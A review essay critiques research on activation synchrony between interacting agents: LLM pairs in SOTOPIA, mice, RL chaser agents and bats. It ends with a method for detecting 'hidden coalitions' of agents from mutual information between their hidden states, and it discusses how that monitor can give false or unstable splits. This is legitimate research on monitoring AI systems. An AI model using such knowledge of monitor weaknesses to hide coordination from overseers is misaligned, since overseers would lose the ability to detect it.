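Zhang and colleagues used 6,500 rows for every pair of models. Mistral-7B-v0.2 paired with itself scored 0.46, Llama-3-8B paired with itself scored 0.75, and Mistral paired with Llama scored 0.55. Replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network changed these scores to 0.47, 0.59 and 0.60, so the extra flexibility didn't reliably help.

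Picking the best of about 30 layers by their scores on the test rows biases the result upward, for the same reason that searching over layers did in the previous section. This seems to matter little for the main result, because the correlation with social performance stayed above 0.7 for every k when Zhang and colleagues averaged over the k best layers instead.

Setting negative values to 0 may matter more. Most of these models are 4,096 neurons wide, and the regression is fitted on 5,200 rows (80% of 6,500), so it has barely more rows than predictors and only a light penalty to limit overfitting. Without setting negative values to 0, some pairs had overall scores below −30. A negative R² means only that this fitted map did worse than guessing the average, though Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the absence of synchrony. A heavier penalty might have revealed a weak relationship in some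 of these layers.

### A passive reader and a shifted partner

Two agents in one conversation have a lot in common besides their interaction, so Zhang and colleagues compared the score with two controls.

The first control replaced one agent with a passive reader, which was the same model given the same background and dialogue but no instruction to reply. The reader's hidden states predicted the partner's significantly less well than the active agent's did, although the score did not fall to zero. The second control kept the real agents but shifted the pairing, so that A's state in one turn was used to predict B's state one or more turns later than usual. This shift lowered the score sharply.

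Zhang and colleagues conclude that synchrony requires both social engagement and closeness in time. The results do rule out the simpler explanations that the score reflects only a fixed resemblance between the two networks or only the topic of the conversation. In either case, shifting the pairing by a turn should have made little difference.

But "engagement" has a rather limited meaning here. A language model's hidden state at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt. A fresh copy of the model given the same prompt a year later would compute the same hidden state, with no partner present and no conversation going on. SyncR² therefore cannot distinguish a live exchange from a replay. The passive reader differs from the active agent only in the wording of its prompt, which lacks the instruction to reply, and this omission affects the position at which Zhang and colleagues read the hidden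 state. A model about to write a line in character is doing a different task from one that has reached the end of a text, and two models doing the same task may well be easier to predict from each other.

The shifted pairing has a similar problem, because it changes the timing and also reduces how much recent text the two prompts share. In the normal pairing, B's prompt contains all the dialogue in A's prompt plus one message. With a shift of one turn, it contains three extra messages. The rule for negative values can also exaggerate the fall, since a layer whose R² drops just below 0 contributes nothing.

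The training and test data also overlap somewhat. No combination of scenario and characters appears on both sides of the split, but each scenario has five pairs of characters. With a random 80/20 split, well over 99% of test conversations have a scenario that also appears in the training data with other characters. A regression can therefore learn B's typical hidden states in, say, the music scenario and predict them whenever A's hidden state indicates that scenario. This includes the effect of B's private goal, because each scenario has its own private goals. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated pairs of characters were not responsible for the score. When no pair appeared on both sides of the split, the three scores above became 0.47, 0.74 and 0.58. Holding out whole scenarios would be a harder test.

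### Removing the shared history

A different control would keep the scenario, characters and turn the same but remove the two agents' conversation with each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this for word choice in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one agent describes an abstract shape and the other has to pick it out from a board of 20. When two people play this game repeatedly, they settle on short names for the shapes, such as "the batman", that make sense mainly to them.

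Wang and colleagues then made artificial pairs by matching rounds from two different real pairs that were discussing the same shape at about the same stage of the game. Both speakers in an artificial pair had experience with the shape, but not with each other. Among humans, the odds that a turn contained shared vocabulary were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. Among agents, the average share of such turns was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in artificial ones. The agents used the same words because they described the same shapes at great length, using about 59 tokens per turn compared with 7 for humans, and would have done so with any partner.

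The same test is possible for hidden states. Zhang and colleagues ran each task three times, so one could pair A's states from the first run with B's from the second, matching scenario, characters and turn. If SyncR² stayed about the same, it would reflect the task, whereas a large drop would mean that the particular conversation contributes something. I would not guess the result from the word-choice experiment, since activations could track a partner in ways that vocabulary doesn't. Without this comparison, it is hard to say how much of a score of 0.55 is due to the partner.

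### Closer relationships

SOTOPIA assigns a relationship to each pair of characters. Zhang and colleagues scored their existing regressions separately on strangers, people who know each other by name, acquaintances, friends and romantic partners. They used groups of equal size and only everyday scenarios that allow several kinds of relationship. This excluded bargaining scenarios, for instance, which always involve strangers. The scores rose as the relationship became closer, which resembles the finding that couples' brains synchronise more than strangers' do.

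The rules of the environment suggest a more mundane explanation. Zhou and colleagues write that strangers see nothing of each other's profiles, acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and friends and romantic partners see everything except secrets. The prompts of closer characters therefore share more text, and one agent's hidden states contain more information about the other from the start. One could separate the two explanations by showing strangers the full profiles, or hiding them from friends, and checking whether the score depends on the relationship or the information.

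### The link to social performance

SyncR² correlates with how well the agents do in SOTOPIA. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, rated every conversation on seven dimensions: goal completion, believability, knowledge gained, secrets kept, effect on the relationship, respect for social rules, and financial benefit. The overall score is the average of these seven ratings (*SOTOPIA-π*, 2024).

This average largely measures conversational competence. In the original tests by Zhou and colleagues, goal completion and believability accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the best model, GPT-4, and the worst, MPT-30b-chat. The weaker models often failed to stay in character or to answer what their partner had said. The judge's ratings also correlated better with human ratings for goal completion (0.60) than for social rules (0.22).

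Across pairs of models, SyncR² and the overall score correlated at 0.88 in the Mistral family, 0.89 in mixed pairs and 0.99 in the Llama family. But Zhang and colleagues point out that newer models tended to have both higher scores and better performance, so general ability could explain both. They therefore controlled separately for two other benchmarks, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long texts.

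| Pairs | Number of pairs | Correlation | Controlling for IFEval | Controlling for MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mixed | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The controlled figures are partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after taking out what a third variable predicts. If 1 is SyncR², 2 is social performance and 3 is the benchmark, the formula is

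r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

Zhang and colleagues write that after these controls the correlation remains positive and significant. It does remain positive. Whether it is significant can be checked with the standard test, which NIST, the US standards institute, gives as an F test with 1 and N − 3 degrees of freedom on the quantity

F = (N − 3) r² / (1 − r²),

where N is the number of observations and r is the partial correlation. For Llama pairs and IFEval, N is 6 and r is 0.27, so F is 0.24 and the p-value is about 0.66. If there were no association at all, one would see a correlation at least this large about two times in three. With six pairs, a partial correlation has to reach roughly 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The Mistral figure of 0.81 therefore misses it as well, with a p-value of about 0.10, and the mixed figure of 0.71 is right on the border.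 The MuSR figures all pass.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.27 doesn't show that the association in Llama pairs is spurious, either. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.27 runs from −0.80 to 0.93, which excludes very little. If instruction following correlates equally with SyncR² and with performance, the formula gives 0.27 only when that correlation is about 0.99. The three quantities rise and fall almost exactly together among Llama pairs, so no statistical adjustment can show which of them matters.

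Even these tests overstate the evidence, because they treat the pairs as independent. The six Llama pairs combine only three models, and each model appears in three pairs. If Llama-3-8B happens to have both predictable hidden states and good social skills, that coincidence affects half the data points.

The three scores given earlier suggest that this concern is real. The mixed pair scored 0.55, between Mistral-7B-v0.2 paired with itself (0.46) and Llama-3-8B paired with itself (0.75). This is the pattern one would expect if each model had its own level of predictability regardless of its partner, but three pairs are too few to prove it. With more models, one could estimate each model's separate contribution and test whether anything about the pairing itself still predicts performance.

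### A buyer and a seller

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a buyer and a seller haggling over a television. The six steps above don't take into account what either agent wants, so agents with conflicting goals can still score high. Haggling may even raise the score, because each agent has to follow the other's offers and anticipate the next one, and an agent that does this well should have hidden states that are informative about its opponent.

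In another of their scenarios, the asking price for a leather loveseat is $50. The buyer has a target of $46 and earns a bonus for paying less, while the seller has a target of $26.50 and earns a bonus for getting more. Any price between the targets earns both agents a bonus, so both benefit from reaching a deal. Within that range, each extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer.

The social performance score also doesn't measure whether the agents' goals agree, because the judge rates each agent on its own goal. At a price of $36, both the buyer and the seller have beaten their targets, so both can get high marks for goal completion. Zhou and colleagues describe most of the scenarios as fundamentally cooperative, but the environment also includes competitive ones, and Zhang and colleagues average over both kinds. A high average therefore means that the agents handled the conversations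 well, whether or not their goals agreed. The scenario writers determined that agreement in advance.

In the paper's loveseat conversation, the agent that speaks first seems to be the designated buyer, but by its second message it is defending the price, and it ends by offering to let its partner have the loveseat for $44. The two appear to have swapped roles. In the music conversation, the agent that was supposed to want the new album proposes Vivaldi in its second message. These are only two examples, but they show that small models can keep up a fluent and friendly exchange while losing track of the goals they were given, which a coupling score would not reveal.

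### Modelling the partner, or reading the same text

Zhang and colleagues suggest two related reasons why one agent's hidden states might predict another's. Agents may model their partner's emotions, beliefs and intentions, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. They may also predict how the partner will behave next, as some neuroscientists think brains do in social situations.

Zhang and colleagues have some direct evidence for this from an extra experiment, in which Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B had to begin each turn by naming their current emotion, chosen from eight, and the type of thing they were about to say, chosen from five. Neither model saw the other's labels. The researchers could still decode the partner's previous and next emotions from a model's hidden states significantly better than by guessing the average. They could predict the type of thing the partner would say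 next only slightly better than chance.

So the hidden states do contain information about the partner's emotional state, but this may reflect only reading comprehension. Someone who reads an angry message knows that the writer is angry and can make a decent guess at the mood of the next message. Similarly, two models that represent the same dialogue well will both represent its emotional tone. Their hidden states could then predict each other without either agent modelling the other's mind in any richer sense.

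Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary similarity measures don't apply here because the agents receive different inputs. The agents' profiles and goals do differ, but the scene description and nearly all of the dialogue are the same for both. SyncR² therefore seems to reflect both coupling and how similarly two models represent the same text.

Research on human conversation offers a way to separate these. *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension* (Zada et al., 2025) uses an explicit model of the language to compare the brains of two people talking. For language models, one could first predict B's hidden state from the text of the dialogue, encoded by a third model that knows neither agent's profile, and then measure how much adding A's hidden state improves the prediction. The text would have to include the message A is about to send. Otherwise,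 A's hidden state could help predict B's just because it contains a good deal of information about that message, which B reads before replying.

I suspect that shared text and general ability account for most of the score, and that tracking the partner may account for some of the rest. The passive-reader control is the best evidence for partner tracking, but it would be stronger if the reader's prompt had differed in fewer ways.

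None of these comparisons would show that coupling makes agents perform better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for intervention experiments. Two agents that exchange only text can affect each other only through their messages, so an experiment would have to alter an agent's hidden states while it writes. Researchers could remove the directions that best predict its partner's activations, remove other directions of similar size in a second set of conversations, and compare how much social performance suffers. If removing the predictive directions did much more damage, and the agent could still follow instructions and reason over long texts as well as before, general ability would no longer be a good explanation. Researchers have tried a version of this on much simpler agents trained to interact.

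## Shared activity between interacting mice and between trained agents

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SyncR², recorded pairs of interacting mice and then pairs of simulated agents. They separated the activity that partners shared from the activity unique to each. In the agents, they could also remove the shared activity and observe the effect on behaviour, a kind of intervention that the language-model study lacks.

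### Synchrony between brains

Neuroscientists have studied synchrony between people for about two decades by recording two brains at once, a method called hyperscanning. Zada et al. scanned pairs of people in free conversation and found the strongest coupling in areas associated with social cognition.

The effect can be modest. *Meso-Py*, a study of mice held in place and brought face to face, found an average correlation of 0.19 between their overall cortical activity while they were together, and about 0 before and after. The standard deviation across trials was 0.23, so some pairs showed no positive correlation. Correlations did not differ significantly between cagemates and strangers.

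Two animals can also have similar brain activity just because they are doing the same thing. *Social context modulates multibrain broadband dynamics and functional brain-to-brain coupling* describes groups of mice that huddle together, which puts all of them in an inactive state at once. Any study of synchrony has to show that shared behavior does not fully explain its correlations.

Synchrony is often seen as a sign of cooperation, perhaps partly because of what researchers have chosen to study. *NeuResonance* (2025) notes that most studies of people used tasks with a shared goal, and relatively few used competition. In the 2025 mouse study, the animals had no task, and some fought.

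### Partial least squares correlation

Zhang, Phi and colleagues used partial least squares correlation (PLSC), which finds a weighted sum of each animal's neural activity, chosen so that the two sums vary together as much as possible.

1. Put each animal's activity in a table with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the tables X and Y.
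2. Form the matrix C = XᵀY / T, where T is the number of moments. The entry in row i and column j is the correlation between neuron i in the first animal and neuron j in the second.
3. Decompose C into W_X Δ W_Yᵀ, using the singular value decomposition. Each column of W_X is a set of weights on the first animal's neurons, and the matching column of W_Y is a set of weights on the second's. The diagonal matrix Δ holds the covariance between each matched pair of weighted sums, from largest to smallest.
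4. Test each matched pair against chance. Shift one recording in time relative to the other by a random amount, recalculate, and repeat for 10,000 shifts. A pair passes if its covariance and its correlation both exceed the 97.5th percentile of the shifted values. Stop counting at the first pair that fails.
5. The pairs that pass are the shared dimensions, and together they make up the shared subspace. Everything perpendicular to it is the unique subspace.

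Suppose the first animal has neurons a and b, and the second has neurons c and d. Neuron a correlates at 0.6 with both c and d, and neuron b correlates with neither, so the rows of C are (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 0). The top shared dimension consists of neuron a in the first animal and an equal mix of c and d in the second, with a covariance of 0.85. Neuron b is unique to the first animal, and the difference between c and d is unique to the second.

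PLSC resembles canonical correlation analysis but maximises covariance instead of correlation, so it is less likely to pick out a strong correlation between two directions that hardly vary. The time shifts in step 4 leave each recording's own rhythm intact, which matters because two slowly varying signals can easily correlate by chance.

PLSC weights each animal's neurons separately, so a shared dimension can represent different things in the two animals. If one group of neurons in the first mouse is active when it attacks, and another group in the second mouse is active when it flees, PLSC will pair them. "Shared" means that the two animals' neural activity is coupled, not that they have similar representations or a common aim.

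"Unique" is also a rather loose label, because it covers all the activity that failed the test, including any with a weak or nonlinear relationship that PLSC missed.

### Mice that chase, attack and defend

The researchers put two mice that had never met into a cage, with a solid divider between them for 10 minutes and then without it for 20. Miniature microscopes recorded activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps regulate social behaviour. The researchers recorded glutamatergic neurons, which mostly excite other neurons, in 13 pairs of mice, and GABAergic neurons, which inhibit other neurons, in 14 pairs.

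During interaction, the shared subspace held about 30% of the variance in GABAergic neurons and about 5% in glutamatergic neurons. With the divider in place, neither cell type had significant shared dimensions. The divided session was only half as long, which makes weak dimensions harder to detect. However, in another control, average activity did not correlate above chance between mice from different pairs, which also suggests that the shared activity depends on interaction.

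Matching movements explain only part of the shared activity. Zhang, Phi and colleagues tracked 75 features of the mice's posture and motion, and only 9% of the variance in these features was coordinated between partners. The shared activity also contained information about the partner's movements that the mouse's own movements did not predict. So a mouse's shared subspace seems to reflect what the other mouse is doing as well as what both are doing together.

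Aggressive pairs had the most shared activity. The top shared dimension in GABAergic neurons was associated especially with attack and similar behaviours, and activity in the two brains was more correlated during aggressive moments than during other social ones. Across the 14 pairs, the percentage of time spent attacking accounted for 68% of the variation in the size of the shared subspace. Zhang, Phi and colleagues suggest that this is because fighting demands close attention to the opponent. A large shared subspace was therefore not a reliable sign of common purpose in these mice.

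### A chaser and an explorer

The artificial agents live on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. The explorer's goal is to visit new tiles. The chaser's goal is to block the explorer by colliding with it, though the chaser also gets some reward for new tiles. Each agent can observe a window of 7 by 7 tiles. Its input is two lists of 100 numbers, with one number per tile of the grid. One list marks the agent's own position. The other marks its partner's position, or contains only zeros when the partner is out of view.

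Each agent has its own recurrent neural network with 256 units, which feeds its hidden state back into itself at the next time step and so retains some information about earlier steps. One readout turns the hidden state into a choice of moving up, down, left or right, and another estimates the reward the agent can expect. The agents learned by trial and error, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, for 20,000 rounds of 4,000 steps. The researchers trained ten pairs from different starting weights.

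At first both agents moved roughly at random. The explorer's rewards then rose steeply as it learned to find new tiles, and fell again as the chaser got better at following it. By the end, the chaser tended to move towards the explorer, collided with it more often and kept it in view for longer. In a non-social version of the task, the agents could not see each other and collisions earned no extra reward. These agents also learned to find new tiles, but they collided no more than untrained ones.

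The trained social agents had significantly more shared dimensions than the non-social agents, and their top dimension was more strongly correlated. Zhang, Phi and colleagues say that shared activity emerged as social interaction did. Their main evidence is this comparison of the two kinds of trained agent. They also tracked a related quantity during training: how much of the activity driving the chaser's actions reflected the explorer's behaviour. It rose in social chasers and fell in non-social ones, and the social chasers in which it was highest made the most collisions.

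Shared input could also explain the shared activity. If each agent sees three tiles in every direction, they come into view of each other at the same moment, and both networks receive a new signal. To test this, the researchers gave non-social agents the same view of the partner, or a view of the whole grid, and still found almost no shared dimensions. This control is convincing if the agents had that view throughout training. If they got it only afterwards, they had never learned to use it, and the training penalty on large weights would have shrunk the connections from those inputs towards zero.

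### Removing the shared dimensions

To find out whether the shared activity mattered for behaviour, Zhang, Phi and colleagues identified the top ten shared dimensions of each pair from recorded episodes. They then ran new episodes in which the chaser's action readout could not use them. If h is the chaser's hidden state and the columns of P are the ten directions, the readout received

h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h

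instead of h. This subtracts the part of h that lies along the ten directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The intervention therefore acted on patterns of activity spread across many units, and did not switch off particular units.

The chasers collided significantly less often, kept the explorer in view less of the time and stayed further from it on average. The article calls the reduction in social actions substantial and shows it in box plots, but does not quantify it in the text.

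Removing activity of any kind might make an agent worse at its task, so the researchers also removed 25 random directions that did not overlap with the ten shared dimensions. These held about as much variance as the shared dimensions, but removing them did not significantly reduce social behaviour.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation like the one between SyncR² and social performance, because the researchers changed the activity and the behaviour changed. PLSC found the ten directions without any labels for collisions or chasing, and changing activity along them affected behaviour in episodes that had not been used to find them.

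The control has a weakness, though, because activity can vary a lot along a direction without affecting what the agent does. The readout computes its four action scores as Wh + b, where W is a matrix with four rows. Removing the shared directions changes the scores by −WPPᵀh. Removing a direction perpendicular to all four rows of W doesn't change the scores, however much the activity varies along it. A good chaser moves in response to the explorer, so its shared dimensions probably overlap with the directions that affect the scores, and random directions may overlap much less. A fairer control would remove directions that change the scores as much as the shared ones do but have little to do with the partner.

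It is also unclear whether the damage was specific to social behaviour. The researchers assessed the altered chasers by collisions, time in view and distance, all of which would also get worse if a chaser moved badly in general. If the altered chasers had still found new tiles as efficiently as before, that would be good evidence that the damage was specific to chasing.

### Information about a partner, or synchrony with it

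*Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, UCLA Health's summary, presents the result as direct evidence that synchronised patterns "causally drive social interactions". The research article is more careful and mostly attributes the effect to the neural components that underlie the shared activity.

Suppose a police driver is following a suspect's car through a city, so the two drivers' steering is correlated. If someone hid the suspect's car from the police driver, the correlation would fall and the chase would end, but the chase would end because the driver could no longer see the car. The correlation was only a by-product of following it. The chaser is in a similar position. It learns only where the explorer is, and only when the explorer is in view. Its shared dimensions probably carry much of this information, and a chaser that can't use it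 will chase badly.

One could separate the two by replacing the chaser's shared activity, instead of removing it, with activity from another episode in which both agents had recently moved in the same way. The chaser's activity would still carry the right information about the explorer's position but would no longer depend on this explorer's hidden states. I expect the chaser would chase about as well as before, which would mean that its chasing had depended on that information.

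Experiments on people can try to change synchrony. To test whether more synchrony makes people feel more connected, *Shaping inter-brain plasticity* gave pairs of strangers live feedback on how synchronised their brains were, and gave a comparison group sham feedback. Synchrony was difficult to increase, and rose significantly only in the third and last session.

These results don't show whether two agents have the same goal. We know the chaser and explorer had different goals because the researchers wrote their rewards. The "social actions" that depended on shared activity were the chaser's attempts to get in the explorer's way, so removing that activity presumably helped the explorer.

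### The same method with other goals

Zhang, Phi and colleagues found shared dimensions in three further tasks, which they chose to vary how far the agents' interests agreed.

| Task | Rewards | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser and explorer | The chaser gains from collisions, the explorer from new tiles | Opposed over collisions |
| Mutual interaction | +1 for each agent when they interact, +0.1 for exploring alone, −0.1 otherwise | Shared |
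| Coins | +1 for picking up any coin, but the partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour | Mixed |
| Gatherer and capturer | The gatherer gains from collecting apples and acorns, the capturer from catching the gatherer | Opposed |

In the coins task, two agents that each take only their own colour both do well. An agent that takes every coin it can reach does better at its partner's expense, but if both do this, both end up worse off than if they had each kept to their own colour. Across the tasks, the agents used three kinds of recurrent network, so the finding doesn't depend on one design. But shared dimensions appeared whether the agents' interests agreed, conflicted or partly conflicted, so we can't tell from shared dimensions alone which case we are looking at.

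A separate group got a similar result with very different agents. In *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated fish that sense their surroundings with electric pulses and can detect one another's pulses up to 100 cm away. Each fish was rewarded for finding food but not for communicating, coordinating or attacking. The trained fish nevertheless competed for food, and larger fish tended to bite smaller ones.

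Singh and colleagues applied PLSC to pairs of these fish. The number of shared dimensions was about the same at distances from 10 cm to 100 cm and fell almost to zero beyond that. The fish also lose track of each other's pulses beyond 100 cm, which fits the view that shared activity depends on information about the partner. The researchers did not remove the shared dimensions to test their effect. They also analysed only one trained policy, which they selected partly because it showed size-dependent inequality in feeding, so it is hard to say how general the pattern is.

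Cooperation can depend on particular units, much as chasing depends on shared dimensions. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of agents that earned a reward only by coordinating the timing of their actions. Some units came to encode decisions to hold back or to proceed, and disrupting them made the agents cooperate less well. Disrupting such units or dimensions can therefore impair either cooperation or chasing, depending on the task, so the impairment alone doesn't show whether the partners' goals agree.

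The mouse experiments in that study include a more informative test. Two mice had to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other, and both then got water. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded each mouse for its own pokes, coordination fell to chance, although the mice were still side by side and poked slightly more often. This showed that the mice had coordinated to get the shared reward. The same approach would work with artificial agents, and it needs no access to their activations.

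### The difference between two brains

Measures of synchrony concentrate on what two brains have in common, and it is tempting to treat the rest as noise. *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, by Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022), shows that the rest has a structure of its own. They recorded the frontal cortex of pairs of fruit bats and split the activity of the two brains, a₁ and a₂, into a mean and a difference:

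mean = ½(a₁ + a₂), difference = ½(a₁ − a₂).

When the bats were in the same chamber, the difference between their brain activity was smaller than the mean and fluctuated faster. When they were in separate chambers, the difference and the mean were about equal in size and speed. The correlation between the brains implies that the difference is smaller than the mean, but not that it fluctuates faster. Zhang, Rose and Yartsev proved this by constructing artificial data with exactly the same correlation as the real recordings, in which the difference changed more slowly than the mean.

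A simple model can explain both findings. Each bat's activity decays at a rate C_S and receives a push of strength C_I from the other bat's activity. This push represents the effects of seeing, hearing and attending to the other bat. The mean then decays at the rate C_S − C_I and the difference at C_S + C_I, so interaction pulls the two brains back together more quickly after they diverge. If C_S is 1 and C_I is 0.5, the mean decays at 0.5 and the difference at 1.5. Under the model's simplest assumptions, the mean then has three times the variance of the difference and fluctuates at about a third of the speed, and the correlation between the brains is 0.5.

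The recorded correlation persisted after the researchers removed all periods when both bats were doing the same thing. In the model, it persisted after the same removal only when C_I was above zero, which suggests that matching behavior alone does not explain it. This result depends on the form of the model. Another common coupling model, based on oscillators, reproduced the correlation but not the speeds.

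Two artificial agents could have the same correlation, averaged over a task, whether they diverge briefly and quickly correct themselves or drift apart slowly throughout. Researchers might distinguish these cases by rescaling each agent's activity along a shared dimension and tracking the difference between them over time.

Zhang, Rose and Yartsev also extended the model to a group of four bats, using one group mean and several dimensions to describe how the bats differ from it. Recordings from four bats in one chamber showed the same broad pattern, in which the mean changed more slowly than the differences. But the group model gives every pair of bats the same coupling strength, so it can't show which members of a larger group are more closely coupled to one another than to the rest.

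## Finding groups of agents from mutual information between hidden states

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) propose a way to find which agents in a system of three or more are coupled more closely to one another than to the rest. They estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of every pair of agents (how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's). They then divide the agents into two groups with as little mutual information between the groups as possible. They hope this will reveal coalitions before any change in behaviour does.

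A coalition here means a set of agents whose hidden states are more tightly coupled to one another than to those of other agents. This is much broader than the everyday meaning. Two mice fighting in a crowded cage might well count as a coalition, since aggressive pairs had the most shared activity in the mouse study.

### Splitting a graph in two

The method represents the agents as points in a graph and links every pair, weighting each link by the mutual information between the two agents' hidden states.

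1. Run the agents for many episodes and record a hidden state for each agent in each episode.
2. Estimate the mutual information between agents i and j, and enter it in row i and column j of a matrix M. Set the diagonal to 0.
3. Add up each row of M to get each agent's total coupling, and put these totals on the diagonal of a matrix D. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2).
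4. Find the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue, known as the Fiedler vector. It has one number for each agent. Agents with positive numbers go in one group and agents with negative numbers in the other.
5. To look for smaller groups, repeat the procedure within each group.

The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every agent the same sign, so it can't divide them. The second eigenvector has both signs, and strongly coupled agents tend to get similar values in it. Von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) derives the procedure as an approximate way to minimise the normalised cut,

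cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B),

where cut(A, B) is the total weight of the links between groups A and B, and vol is the sum of a group's row totals. Dividing by vol discourages splits that merely detach one weakly coupled agent. An exact search would have to consider every possible split, and their number roughly doubles with each added agent. Allowing group membership to be any real number, instead of one of two fixed values, turns the search into an eigenvector problem that a computer can solve quickly.

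Suppose four agents have the following mutual information.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Every row sums to 1.2. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L is 2/3, and its eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½), so the method puts agents 1 and 2 in one group and agents 3 and 4 in the other. The normalised cut is 0.67, compared with 1.33 for separating one agent from the other three.

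Berg and colleagues use two numbers to describe a split. The first, R, is the average mutual information within groups divided by the average across them, which is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 here. The second is the share of all mutual information that crosses the cut. The six links total 2.4 and the four that cross total 0.8, so the share is one third. Bailey and Schneider (2026) introduced this share in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition* as a measure of how far a system resists division into parts, so a low share suggests separate groups.

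The method returns a split even when there are no groups. If all six links had a weight of 0.4, R would be 1 for every split, and three eigenvectors would tie for second place, so rounding errors or noise would determine which split the method returned. The share crossing the cut would be two thirds for an even split and one half for a split that detached one agent. Bailey and Schneider saw this problem in perfectly synchronised simulated oscillators. The share kept fluctuating because the split was unstable, although the coupling never changed. Berg and colleagues mostly judge their splits by whether they match groups the researchers created, but someone monitoring real agents wouldn't know the right answer in advance.

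### An average over single neurons

Estimating mutual information between whole hidden states is difficult, so Berg and colleagues use a simpler quantity. For the agents they trained, they sample 8 neurons from each agent and sort each neuron's values over 150 episodes into 8 bins. They then estimate the mutual information for all 64 pairs of neurons across the two agents and average the results.

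This average can be far smaller than the mutual information between the hidden states. Suppose one sampled neuron in each agent encodes the same coin toss, and the other seven are unrelated to anything in the other agent. The two hidden states share 1 bit of information, but only one of the 64 neuron pairs shares it, so the average is about 0.016 bits.

Estimates from limited data are also too high. Even when two neurons are independent, their values will by chance fall into some combinations of bins more often than expected. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the approximate size of this bias as

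(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n),

where r and s are the numbers of bins and n is the number of observations. For 8 bins and 150 episodes, it comes to 49/300, or about 0.16 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The true figure may be lower, because bins of equal width can leave some bins nearly empty.

Such a floor pulls R towards 1. If the true values were 0.08 nats within groups and 0.02 across them, R should be 4, but adding 0.16 to both would make it 0.24 / 0.18, or 1.33. *Bias-Corrected Estimators* recommends subtracting the expected bias, but Berg and colleagues don't describe doing this. The floor is roughly equal for all pairs, so it shouldn't create false groups by itself, but it makes the size of R hard to interpret.

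### Twelve agents in three groups

For their main experiment, Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. Members of a group received the same group target as part of their input, and partners in a pair also shared a second target. Each agent's reward was proportional to the share of its group that chose the group's most common action, with a bonus of 0.5 if the agent and its partner chose the same action. The agents learned by trial and error over 20,000 episodes, and agreement within groups passed 95% by episode 5,000.

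The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. In four of them, the first cut separated one whole group from the other two, and in the fifth it misplaced one agent. Only three of the 2,047 ways to divide twelve agents in two separate one whole group from the other two, so four successes in five runs is far better than chance.

Berg and colleagues also report that further cuts recovered all six pairs in every seed. However, they count a pair as recovered if both partners end up on the same side of the next cut. The first cut leaves eight agents on one side. If the next cut only separated the two groups among them, all four of their pairs would count as recovered, even though none had been distinguished from the rest of its group. It is also unclear how all six pairs could be recovered in the seed with the misplaced agent, since the first cut should already have separated that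 agent from its partner.

In a second experiment, agents 2 and 4 swapped groups after 10,000 episodes, and training continued to episode 25,000. The average reward dipped and then returned to its earlier level. In all five seeds, each agent came to share more mutual information with its new group than with its old one, and the method found the new groups and pairs.

Berg and colleagues conclude that the method can track a reorganisation that does not show in observable behaviour. The reorganisation did not show in the final reward, but a record of which agents chose the same actions would probably have revealed the new groups, because agents 2 and 4 had to coordinate with different partners after the swap. The researchers used this kind of record in their next experiment, and it identified the groups perfectly.

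### Agents that agree without interacting

Berg and colleagues also tested whether the method would wrongly classify agents as a coalition when they act alike but have never interacted. They divided another twelve agents into three groups, assigned each group a fixed random rule that turned 8 input numbers into one of four actions, and trained each agent separately to reproduce its group's rule. The agents exchanged no messages, shared no weights and earned no rewards that depended on one another. On identical inputs, members of the same group chose the same action 98.4% of the time.

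The researchers then gave every agent its own independent stream of random inputs and computed the mutual information. R was 1.01, and the split did not isolate any of the three groups. They also used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, to measure how well different methods recovered the groups. Two methods that clustered the agents by their actions scored 1.00, while the split based on mutual information scored 0.22.

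When the researchers gave all the agents the same inputs instead, the three groups reappeared in the mutual information. They conclude that independent inputs are necessary to avoid false groups. They also argue that their method measures genuine coupling, because they found none between agents that had only learned to behave alike.

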